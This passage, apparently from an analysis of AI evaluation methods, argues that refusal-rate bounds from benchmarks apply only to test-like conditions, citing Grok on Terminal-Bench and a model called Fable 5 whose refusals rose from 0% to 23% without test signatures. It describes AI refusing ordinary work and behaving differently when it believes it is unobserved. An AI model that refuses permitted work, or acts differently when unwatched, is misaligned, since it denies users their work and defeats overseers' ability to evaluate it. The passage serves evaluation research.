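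The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. On Terminal-Bench, with signatures still available, Grok refused 0.43% of requests, which is four times the upper bound calculated from its SWE-bench results assuming independence. Fable 5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 23% when the signatures and the instructions about them were absent. More tests of the original kind would have narrowed the bound without revealing either difference. An AI that refuses only when it believes nobody is testing it could pass any number of these tests.
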